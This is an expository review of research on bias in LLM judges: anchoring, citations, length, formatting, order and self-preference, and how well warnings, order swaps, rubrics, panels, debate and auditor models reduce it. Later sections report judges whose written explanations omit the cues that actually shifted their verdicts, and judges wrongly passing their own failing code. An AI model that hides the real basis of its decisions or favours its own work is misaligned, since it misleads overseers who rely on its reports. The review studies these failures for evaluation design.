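When two answers had the same content and one also had citations, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 85.8% of the time with the ordinary prompt, and Claude chose it 50.9% of the time. With a strict prompt, both called a tie every time, so neither overcorrected by choosing the plain answer. When one answer was right and the other wrong, accuracy stayed at 93% or higher. In some of these pairs, the right answer had the citations.

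These results support the optimistic reading for obvious mistakes. They do not rule out a small penalty, because the researchers made the wrong answers by changing the final answer, for example from "yes" to "no", which strong judges easily notice. The citations also repeated real evidence from the source, while Yin and colleagues and Lukassen and colleagues used invented references. A judge could reasonably trust one kind and distrust the other.

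The warnings also led some judges to call ties when one answer had better supporting evidence. In 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but a step in the evidence was missing or weaker in the answer with citations. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the plain answer every time, so the citations had not misled them. With the second-strictest prompt, Claude called a tie in 28.5% of its verdicts and DeepSeek in 21%, even though that prompt allowed them to break ties based on the completeness of the evidence.

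With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer only 2% of the time, mostly because the prompt told it to ignore differences in supporting detail. The ties under the milder prompt are more worrying because that prompt resembles the instructions people really use. The result also varied with the task. On 50 pairs of financial calculations, with the same level of warning, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time and DeepSeek only 46%.

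Zhao and colleagues also tried removing the citations before the comparison. One call rewrote both answers as a list of conclusions, evidence and missing steps, and a second call compared the lists. The judges then chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of the 100 pairs, but this cost five to six times as much as a single call. The first call also did some of the grading, since it had to record which steps were missing.

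### The same warning on two tasks

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested GPT-4.1 as a judge with and without a biasing cue, an earlier grade left in the prompt. This is common when one judge's output feeds into another's. They tested both conditions with an ordinary prompt and with a warning to disregard earlier scores and other information about previous attempts.

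On one summary, scored from 0 to 5, the researchers added low earlier scores that had nothing to do with its quality.

| Prompt | No earlier score | Low earlier score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Reasoning prompt | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

The warning raised the cued score by 0.23 and the uncued score by 0.26, so the judge became more generous but was as biased as before. A tester who looked only at the cued scores, in the second column, would think that the warning had worked.

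The warning did help on another task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted messages into three categories for a compliance system. The researchers gave it a wrong earlier label for 219 messages that the original system had classified correctly. With the ordinary prompt, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was included. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 2 to 14 points, so the warning probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

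The judge didn't appear to overcorrect, either. When the judge was warned, the share of verdicts that matched the wrong label was 0.9 points higher with the label present than without it. That share would have fallen if the judge had started to reject whatever label it saw.

The warning helped less on 222 messages that the original system had mislabeled. Leaving the wrong label in the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's correction rate by 10.4 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and by 7.2 points with the warning.

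### Why the studies disagree

These studies don't show whether newer models follow warnings better, because none gave old and new judges the same warning on the same items. The most favourable results come from 2026 models, while Hwang and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5, which dates from 2024. But DeepSeek-V3, also from 2024, gained 29 points from the targeted prompt against a false majority, and Gemma 4, from 2026, gained nothing from a warning about length. GPT-4.1 followed the same length warning on one task but not on another.

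The kind of cue better explains when warnings help. A citation, a majority claim or an earlier label is a separate statement that the judge can ignore. Length and formatting are features of the whole answer, and the warnings barely changed accuracy on those cues.

The effect of a warning also depends on what else the judge can use to assess an answer once it ignores the cue. The questions with false citations are about common misconceptions, such as whether charging a phone past 100% damages it, and a strong model can often answer them correctly. The tests of length and formatting use mathematics problems, where the judge has to find a mistake. A warning can stop it from trusting a neat layout, but it still has to check the calculation, and the standard prompt leaves no room to write one out. This would also explain why self-review, which does leave room, helped more on both tests. The persuasion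 experiment is consistent with this, since it asked a fairly small model to grade flawed mathematics.

Test design makes some of the disagreement look larger than it is. Hwang et al. looked for changes in effects that were already tiny. Wang et al. and Yin et al. measured accuracy with the cue on wrong answers, which can overstate how well a remedy works, and neither measured accuracy with the remedy but no cue. The 2025 and 2026 results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that the effectiveness of warnings has changed.

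### Warnings in grading student work

Such warnings suit the grading of student work, because a teacher may want to grade the argument and not the English. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammatical errors, in informal language, and with the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, using a prompt that told them not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

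Both judges still took points off the essays. Llama deducted 1.90 points for informal language, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.60 for grammatical errors, while Qwen deducted 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30 for the same features. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 penalties was statistically significant.

Jadhav and colleagues describe this as a failure of prompt-based debiasing. The instruction was not enough to remove the penalty, but every grading prompt in the experiment included it, so we can't tell whether it made the penalty smaller. The essay results are also harder to interpret than the mathematics results, because turning a formal argument into slang can make it less precise, and a judge that lowers the grade for that reason is not necessarily disobeying the instruction.

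*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) also found bias in the grading of student work, but did not test a warning. It studied GPT-4o as a grader using more than 25,000 student essays. The model's scoring errors for non-native English speakers were larger when it correctly recognised them as non-native. It can do this from the writing alone, so deleting names and other personal details won't solve the problem.

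*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of reports by graduate students in software engineering, found that an LLM's earlier grading in a conversation affected its later grades. It recommends grading each report in a separate session, so that earlier grades can't act as a cue. It leaves for future work whether telling the LLM to ignore the history would also help.

A warning may be the only inexpensive way to reduce bias from writing style. A school can run a small paired test of it on strong and weak essays, each written in two styles. The warning is useful if it narrows the score gap between styles and the judge still separates strong essays from weak ones. The school should then use it for every student, because a warning can raise grades even when an essay contains no biasing cue, as it did with GPT-4.1.

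## Changing the order, the rubric or the number of judges

A warning works only if the judge follows it. Other remedies change how the evaluation is run. A designer can show the answers in both orders, supply a rubric (a list of scoring criteria), delete the cue beforehand, or collect verdicts from several judges. In April 2026, Soumik compared many of these procedures on the five judges used to test the reasoning prompt. Soumik counts nine strategies, including the baseline, and the main tables cover five.

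In the order swap, the judge compares each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and the result is a tie unless the two verdicts agree. With the rubric, the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 and gives a separate verdict. The combined strategy combines the rubric with step-by-step reasoning in one prompt and runs it in both orders.

Each cell lists the results for the baseline, the order swap, the rubric and the combined strategy, in that order.

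| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench (%) | Accuracy on LLMBar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0, 58.8, 60.0, 69.5 | 74.0, 70.0, 74.0, 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5, 68.2, 65.5, 71.0 | 80.0, 78.5, 82.0, 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0, 68.0, 67.2, 69.5 | 66.5, 60.0, 58.5, 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0, 66.5, 64.0, 65.7 | 73.4, 62.3, 71.9, 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0, 66.7, 66.0, 65.5 | 83.5, 76.0, 84.0, 76.5 |

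On MT-Bench, the combined strategy gained 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash, but almost nothing for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. Soumik's abstract lists three improvements that remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons, but later passages include only the two from the combined strategy. The third, Claude's gain from the reasoning prompt alone, passes only one of the study's two tests, while the other two pass both.

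Part of the improvement comes from ties. People called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs a tie, but Flash gave only 17 ties with the baseline prompt and 65 with the combined strategy. Its net gain was 30 correct verdicts, so the 48 extra ties could account for all of it. Claude's ties fell from 98 to 50, and reasoning alone accounted for 7.3 points of its 11.5-point gain.

### Better agreement did not mean less bias

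Soumik scored each bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. The baseline preference for formatted answers was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

The combined strategy barely changed the preference for formatting. Claude's score rose to 0.73, Gemini Pro's fell to 0.74 and Llama's fell to 0.35. Swapping the order changed formatting scores by at most 0.06. Only the reasoning prompt clearly reduced these scores, and it did so for just some of the judges.

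No strategy reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge. The combined strategy moved four of the five judges towards the longer answer. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to 0.28, for example, and Claude's from −0.12 to 0.14. Only Gemini Pro's score fell, from 0.40 to 0.32.

One of the paper's main claims is that every judge prefers the shorter answer when the extra words are filler, but in its results only Claude clearly shows this preference. The claim may be left over from an earlier analysis that, as Soumik acknowledges, confounded an answer's length with its position in the prompt.

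### What an order swap can remove

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a simple way to separate a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for the answer's position in the prompt. It scores the judge's verdict from +2 ("the first answer is much better") to −2 ("the second is much better").

```
first order:     v1 =  q + b
swapped order:   v2 = −q + b

q = (v1 − v2) / 2     preference for the answer
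b = (v1 + v2) / 2     preference for the first slot
```

Suppose the judge rates an answer "much better" when it comes first (+2) but calls a tie when it comes second (0). The judge then slightly prefers the answer (q = 1) and also favors the first position (b = 1). Averaging the scores from the two orders removes b. A preference for headings or length applies in either position, so it stays in q after averaging.

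Soumik's order-bias scores are at most 0.04, much lower than the formatting scores, but that test used identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. When the answers differed, swapping their order added between 33 and 69 ties per judge on the 400 MT-Bench pairs, though some of those changed verdicts are noise.

Other recent tests found much larger order effects. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs when the order changed, and Llama 3 8B did so on 76%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in 142 comparisons, and its preference for the second summary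 was much weaker.

Prompt layout can reverse the direction of a judge's position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of verdicts reversed when the summaries were swapped, depending on the judge and layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, mostly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them.

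The researchers then allowed the judges to answer "equal" and had them consider each criterion separately before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%. This doesn't show that the judges became more accurate, because a judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent.

### Why swapping lowered accuracy on LLMBar

The order swap lowered accuracy on LLMBar for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik attributes the drop to the swap turning correct verdicts into ties. The benchmark's design supports this explanation, since one answer in every LLMBar pair is objectively better and a tie is therefore always wrong (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*).

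```
accuracy after swapping = share right in both orders
                        = baseline accuracy − share right only in the first order
```

Under this scoring rule, swapping the order can raise accuracy on LLMBar only through noise, even if it reveals a real order bias. The size of the fall in accuracy indicates how often the judges changed their verdict between orders. If they were right only in the first order as often as only in the second, the rate of changed verdicts is about twice the fall. As a rough check, the last column of the table gives the extra ties that swapping produced on MT-Bench.

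| Judge | Fall on LLMBar | Implied disagreement | Extra ties on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 points | 22% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 15% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0 | 8% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5 | 3% | 9% |

The rates are similar for every judge except Flash, so ordinary disagreement between the two orders is enough to explain the losses.

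An earlier experiment by Zeng and colleagues tests this more directly because it made GPT-4 choose. When its verdicts on the two answer orders disagreed, GPT-4 read both of its explanations and made a final decision. With a reasoning prompt, GPT-4 had averaged 80.2% accuracy over the two orders and contradicted itself on 11.7% of pairs. Counting those pairs as ties would have lowered its accuracy to about 74.4%, while the final decision raised it to 83.0%. The loss therefore comes from counting disagreements as ties, not from showing the answers in both orders. However, the same model scored 83.7% with a single prompt that asked only for a verdict, so the extra calls improved consistency but not accuracy.

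Whether a disagreement should count as a tie depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons on which judges are inconsistent are often those that matter least for ranking models. But a disagreement doesn't prove that two answers are equally good. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), four judges compared passages by how well they answered a search query, and 24% to 45% of the comparisons ended in a tie after the order was swapped. The judges were right at least 85% of the time when they had a consistent preference, but in nearly a third of cases they treated an unacceptable passage as equal to the best one. If one answer must be right, a disagreement should go to a third comparison or a person.

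### Scoring by rubric

Soumik's rubric changed agreement on MT-Bench by no more than 2.2 points but lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 8 points. The wrong answers in LLMBar are often polished responses to a slightly different request, so a rubric that includes clarity and depth may raise their scores.

Zeng and colleagues had more success asking the judge, in a short list of rules, to prioritize whether an answer carries out the instruction. The rules raised the accuracy of GPT-4's plain verdicts from 77.2% to 83.7%. A useful rubric therefore has to specify which criterion decides the grade. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which detailed rubrics helped on reasoning tasks but hurt on coding tasks when they included irrelevant criteria.

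A rubric can also introduce new cues, among which the survey lists the order of the criteria, the score labels, and any example score in the prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges prefer scores at certain positions in the list of options. Its remedy is to repeat the evaluation with the list rearranged, so that each score appears equally often in each position.

Judges overrate their own work even when the criteria are objective. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used the hidden tests of a coding benchmark as yes-or-no criteria. The judge had to say whether a program passed each test, and the actual test results showed whether the judge was right. Eight of 12 judges wrongly passed their own failing programs significantly more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own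 at 20 times the rate for unrelated models, although it was right on 97% of all criteria. Some of this may not be favouritism, since a model that misread the task when writing the program may misread it again when judging.

On a test of instruction following, self-preference was still much weaker with the rubric than with pairwise grading. Scoring each answer on a numerical scale did about as well as the rubric.

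### Removing the cue before judging

Deleting comments from code barely reduces the judge's accuracy, but other cues are harder to remove. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same formatting before judging, but didn't test this. The conversion makes most sense when layout isn't part of the grade. Claude and Gemini Pro chose the formatted version every time in mathematics, but Claude showed no preference in creative writing. The judges may therefore partly be responding to a real benefit of headings and lists in technical answers.

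A judge can still favour its own answers after names are removed if it responds to their style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers without being told which model had written them. Seven of the eight favoured their own answers, even though there was no rubric that might have rewarded their style. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges ranked the same answers.

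To control for length, answers can be made equally long. Zarei and colleagues set a target of 10% of the article's length, counted the words in each summary, and had the model rewrite it until it was within a tenth of the target. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner before the rewriting and 57% afterwards. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

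This method reduced a length effect more than the other remedies did, but some of that reduction may not be a reduction in bias, because the longer drafts may have contained more useful information. Soumik's judges correctly chose the longer answer at least 88% of the time when the shorter one was a truncated copy. The method also requires control over the model that writes the answers, which rules out cases like student essays, where a teacher can set a word limit but can't have a program rewrite each submission to fit it.

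### Why more votes don't cancel a shared bias

Suppose five judges each give the right verdict 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote will then be right 94% of the time. Now suppose a cue makes all five more likely to approve a wrong answer.

| Effect of the cue on wrong answers | One judge is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 80% | 94% |
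| Mild | 70% | 84% |
| Strong | 60% | 68% |
| Very strong | 40% | 32% |

With the strong cue, a single judge loses 20 points and the panel loses 26. With the very strong cue, the losses are 40 and 62 points. Voting strengthens any tendency the judges share, whether that tendency is right or wrong.

In Soumik's formatting test, five LLM judges compared 30 pairs with the same content and chose the formatted version 97%, 90%, 83%, 73% and 53% of the time, an average of 79%. If they voted independently at those rates, the majority would choose it about 95% of the time. The two human readers chose it 57% of the time.

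A panel works better when its members' biases favour different answers, as with self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. A panel is therefore a partial remedy even in this favourable case.

### How independent are the votes?

The 94% figure is also correct only if the votes are independent, and real votes are not. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, measured the dependence between repeated votes from the same model. Its formula uses p, the accuracy of a single vote, and ρ, the correlation between errors, which is 0 when votes are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together.

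```
s = 1/ρ − 1
q is drawn from a Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s) distribution for each item
jury accuracy = average chance that most of the K votes are right,
                when each vote is right with probability q
```

If ρ is high, q is close to 0 or 1 for most items, so the judge usually repeats the same verdict, whether right or wrong. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, five votes would raise accuracy to 80.7% if ρ were 0.7 and leave it at 80.0% if ρ were 0.95. The formula's predictions had a median error of 0.8 points on LLMBar, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed the votes were independent.

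Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about two independent votes.

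```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)
                = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18
```

On the main dataset, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges' votes had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a tester needs known answers to identify that judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation between them to 0.456, which made the panel equivalent to even fewer independent votes.

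The right answer in these datasets is the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the errors the judges share may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the effective number of votes was also about two on RewardBench, where the better answer is known. All nine judges leaned towards the first answer there, even though they were told not to. A majority vote would not remove that bias unless the tester varied the order of the answers.

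### Letting judges discuss the verdict

Judges in a debate can influence one another, so a bad argument may spread. In *Judging with Many Minds* (May 2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested a debate in which a critic challenges the judge's verdict and the judge then decides again. They measured how many verdicts stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one, added a claim that the majority preferred one, or asked the judges to reason first.

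After one round of debate, consistency fell on all four measures, for all nine judge-critic pairings and on both datasets. When DeepSeek-V3 debated itself on MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after an order swap fell from 82.1% to 71.5%. Two more rounds didn't restore it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Debate clearly made these judges less consistent, but the measure also counts verdicts that change by chance, so some of the effect may be noise. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, which could make the final verdict less stable even without a cue. On MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V3's largest fall in consistency, 12.5 points, came from the request to reason first, which adds no cue in favour of either answer, while its consistency under a majority claim fell by only 2.7 points.

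It was safer to have a separate model, or "meta-judge", read several judges' verdicts and reach its own conclusion. Its consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's, and larger panels made it less sensitive to answer order. When GPT-4o-mini read four judges' verdicts, its consistency under an order swap rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on one dataset and from 79.3% to 81.9% on the other.

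The researchers also tried a critic modified internally so that answer order couldn't affect it. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini kept 83.1% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers swapped places, compared with 64.8% when it debated itself. Llama 3.3 70B benefited less, and on the second dataset it was less consistent than without any debate (78.8% versus 82.3%).

The July 2026 jury study also tested debate and found large gains in accuracy when a weak judge debated a strong one. Qwen3-4B gained 24.3 points by debating GLM-5.1 and reached 89.7% on LLMBar. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself, so the debate was no more accurate than the stronger judge alone. Some of the gain may also have come from later rounds correcting recording errors, because the software recorded the first answer as the choice whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict.

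### Having another model check the verdict

An auditor is a second model that reads the first judge's reasoning and makes the final decision. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, July 2026) tested five auditors on the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B. The auditors saw the same cue as the judge and received no warning about bias. The table shows accuracy on exam questions when the cue supported a wrong answer or, in the case of the irrelevant detail, distracted from the question.

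| Auditor | False majority | Expert endorsement | Irrelevant detail | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

GPT-4o helped substantially as an auditor when the cue was an expert endorsement, as did GLM-5 when the cue was the user's opinion. But 13 of the 20 combinations of auditor and cue lowered accuracy, two of them by more than 40 points.

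In one of the worst results, Kimi was right only 40.0% of the time when it audited Qwen under a false majority, even though Kimi alone was right 87.5% of the time and Qwen 83.0%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that resisting a bias and correcting it in another model are different abilities. The wording of the audit prompt may also have contributed. The published version asks which response is better and gives "A or B" as the answer format, but the exam questions come from a set whose questions usually have ten options. If the researchers used that prompt unchanged, an auditor that followed it literally often could not have given the right answer.

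The last model in a chain seems to matter most. The researchers ran the same six models in three different orders under a false majority. Accuracy was 39.0% when Kimi came last, 61.5% when GLM-5 came last and 83.5% when Qwen came last. Kimi and GLM-5 had scored about the same as sole auditors, and Qwen had scored about the same alone, so the earlier checks added little.

Choosing the auditor by type of cue worked better. With GPT-4o auditing three of the cues and GLM-5 auditing the user-opinion cue, accuracy on held-out questions was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited every cue and 80.5% without an auditor. The whole advantage over using only GPT-4o came from the user-opinion cue. Kimi judging alone averaged 88.6% on the full set of questions, so replacing the judge would have worked about as well as auditing it, without the second call.

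This selection also requires knowing which cue is present. In the experiment, a script could find the cue by searching the prompt for words such as "majority" or "professor". A script that finds the cue this reliably can usually also delete the sentence containing it before the first judge reads the prompt.

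## Whether the judge's written reasons reveal the bias

Suppose a judge approves the `largest` function with its boastful comment and explains that the loop checks every number and keeps the biggest. The comment may have influenced the verdict even though the explanation doesn't mention it. The same judge might have rejected the function without the comment, and a reader couldn't tell that from this explanation alone.

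### Measuring how often the reasons admit the cue

A tester can extend the paired test to check whether the judge's explanations reveal the bias. For each item whose verdict changed, the tester looks at whether the explanation of the cued verdict cites the cue as a reason. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these explanations that cite the cue.

```
acknowledgement rate = 100 × (changed verdicts whose explanation cites the cue)
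                           / (all changed verdicts)
```

Suppose 20 of 100 verdicts change when the comment is added, and 3 of the 20 explanations mention it. The acknowledgement rate is 15%, and someone who only read the explanations would miss the other 17 cases. Some of those 17 verdicts may have changed by chance, in which case leaving the comment out of the explanation would be accurate.

Some papers divide by all explanations instead. If the judge also cites the comment in 2 of the 80 cases where the verdict stayed the same, the rate by that definition is 5 in 100, or 5%. Only the first definition measures the share of changed verdicts that a reader could have explained.

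### Two studies of unacknowledged cues

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, September 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The researchers added a sentence about each answer's source (a human, an expert, an LLM or unknown) or its date (1950 or 2025), then swapped the labels and asked again.

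GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. With this 30-point shift, the answer labelled 2025 won 65% of all verdicts. Gemini's shift was 16 points. Labelling one story as human-written and the other as LLM-written shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points and Gemini's by 22. Neither judge acknowledged any of the cues in its explanations, which cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

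The follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026), covers six judges and adds cues about the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Both papers calculate the acknowledgement rate over all explanations. For stories, the table shows the shift in points, followed by the acknowledgement rate.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
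|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16, 0% | 16, 0% | 8, 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9, 1% | 7, 0% | 19, 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31, 0% | 45, 1.5% | 35, 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29, 5% | 25, 0% | 74, 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71, 0% | 25, 0% | 65, 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14, 0% | 11, 0% | 46, 5.5% |

Age had a smaller effect. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories shifted by 29 points towards the older author and GPT-4o's by 8, and no explanation of a story verdict mentioned age. Gender shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and no judge cited it. With only 100 pairs per condition, shifts that small could easily be due to chance.

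On the ELI5 questions, Gemma cited the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, while the other four judges never did. For education, the rates were 58% for Gemma and 76% for Qwen, against 7% or less for the others. Citing the date more often did not make these two judges fairer, because the date still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points.

A cue's appearance in an explanation doesn't prove that it affected the verdict, either. The author's ethnicity appeared in 25% of Gemma's ELI5 explanations and 46% of Qwen's, yet swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by 0 and 3 points, respectively. The papers' "verdict shift rate" is a net figure, so opposite changes may have cancelled out. Still, a reader who counted mentions would have suspected an ethnicity bias in Qwen and missed the much larger date bias in GPT-4o.

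GPT-4o's date shifts are identical in the two papers and probably come from the same runs. More importantly, the published prompt requires the chosen answer first and "a brief explanation" second, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice. The prompt also instructs the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which may explain why the judges gave their reasons in those terms. The studies show that an explanation given after a verdict is poor evidence of fairness, but they don't test a judge that reasons first.

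### When the reasoning comes first

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied seven models that reasoned in writing about job, loan and university applications. They used the same paired test, though on decisions about people rather than grades. The researchers changed one attribute of an application, kept the cases where the decision changed, and had another model check whether the reasoning cited that attribute. They counted a bias as unacknowledged if it was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the attribute in at most 30% of those cases.

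Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It didn't cite religion in either decision. Both applications had the same debt-to-income ratio, which it called an insurmountable concern in the first but considered outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

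The 12.4% figure probably understates how often the model disclosed religion's influence when there was any. A 3.7-point shift is a net change of about 92 decisions, and the published significance level implies that about 350 changed in total, roughly 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. If chance changes split evenly, as many as 260 of the 350 may have had nothing to do with religion.

Training a model to reason did not reduce its number of unacknowledged biases in the one comparison available. On the loan task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many as its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though not the same ones.

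### Reasons that produce a verdict and reasons written to fit one

An explanation that omits the cue could still have helped to produce the verdict. The cue may change what the judge writes, and the writing may then change what it decides. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated this route from the cue's direct effect by mixing prompts and reasoning from different runs. Applied to a judge that approves or rejects code, their calculation would be:

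```
direct effect = P(approve | cue, reasons written without cue)
              − P(approve | no cue, reasons written without cue)

effect through the reasons
              = P(approve | no cue, reasons written with cue)
              − P(approve | no cue, reasons written without cue)
```

Suppose the judge approves a wrong program 30% of the time when the comment is absent from the prompt and the reasoning was written without it. Adding the comment to the prompt but keeping the same reasoning raises the rate to 40%. Leaving the comment out but pasting in reasoning written with it present raises the rate from 30% to 50%. The comment's direct effect is then 10 percentage points, and its effect through the reasoning is 20. If the second effect were zero, the written reasoning would have no influence on the verdict.

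Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on models answering multiple-choice questions, using the hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They kept only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. In all nine combinations of three small models and three datasets, that reasoning still moved the models towards the hinted answer after the hint was removed. They conclude that reasoning which omits a cue may still have affected the answer. This reasonably supports the view that reasoning is part of how the model decides, but it makes a judge harder to audit, because a cue can work through reasons that never mention it.

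In a May 2026 causal study of LLM judges, Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanations that five small open judges gave for summaries with and without labels. If the explanations were based only on the texts, they should not change when labels are added. A change would therefore point to the labels' influence, even where the verdict stayed the same. The researchers also showed the judges swapped labels and later corrected them. In most of the tests, the same LLM had written both summaries.

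After the correction, judges that gave a direct verdict reversed it in 76% to 85% of cases, and judges told to consider set criteria did so in 76% to 82% of cases. Judges that had to lock their notes before scoring reversed their verdicts in only 5% to 22% of cases. Most of their verdicts were ties, which leaves less to reverse, but the ties were usually reasonable. Of 100 pairs checked by two people, one called 94 ties and the other called 92 ties.

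The reversals may partly be a reaction to being corrected. When asked for a direct verdict without labels, Mistral-7B split 550 to 450 between the two summaries. With labels, it chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, whether the labels were true or swapped. A judge that followed the labels would have switched its choices when they were swapped. Adding labels clearly changed Mistral-7B's verdicts, but the direction of the change did not depend on which summary had which label.

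The evidence on explanations is suggestive but unreliable. Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed heavily even when the verdict did not, by an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, unrelated texts would score about 0.5, and scores this high would mean that the explanations had nearly opposite meanings. That is implausible for defences of the same verdict, so the figures were probably calculated another way.

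Their test with padded summaries gives more believable results. With a direct verdict, explanations changed by 0.14 to 0.18 when the verdict stayed the same, and the wording of 30% to 55% of explanations favoured the padding. These figures were higher with set criteria (0.22 to 0.28 and 48% to 70%) and lower with locked notes (0.08 to 0.11 and 15% to 26%). The criteria seem to have given the judges more ways to praise the padding. However, the published prompt for the criteria condition puts the verdict before the explanation in the output, so these results may not show what happens when a judge works through the criteria first.

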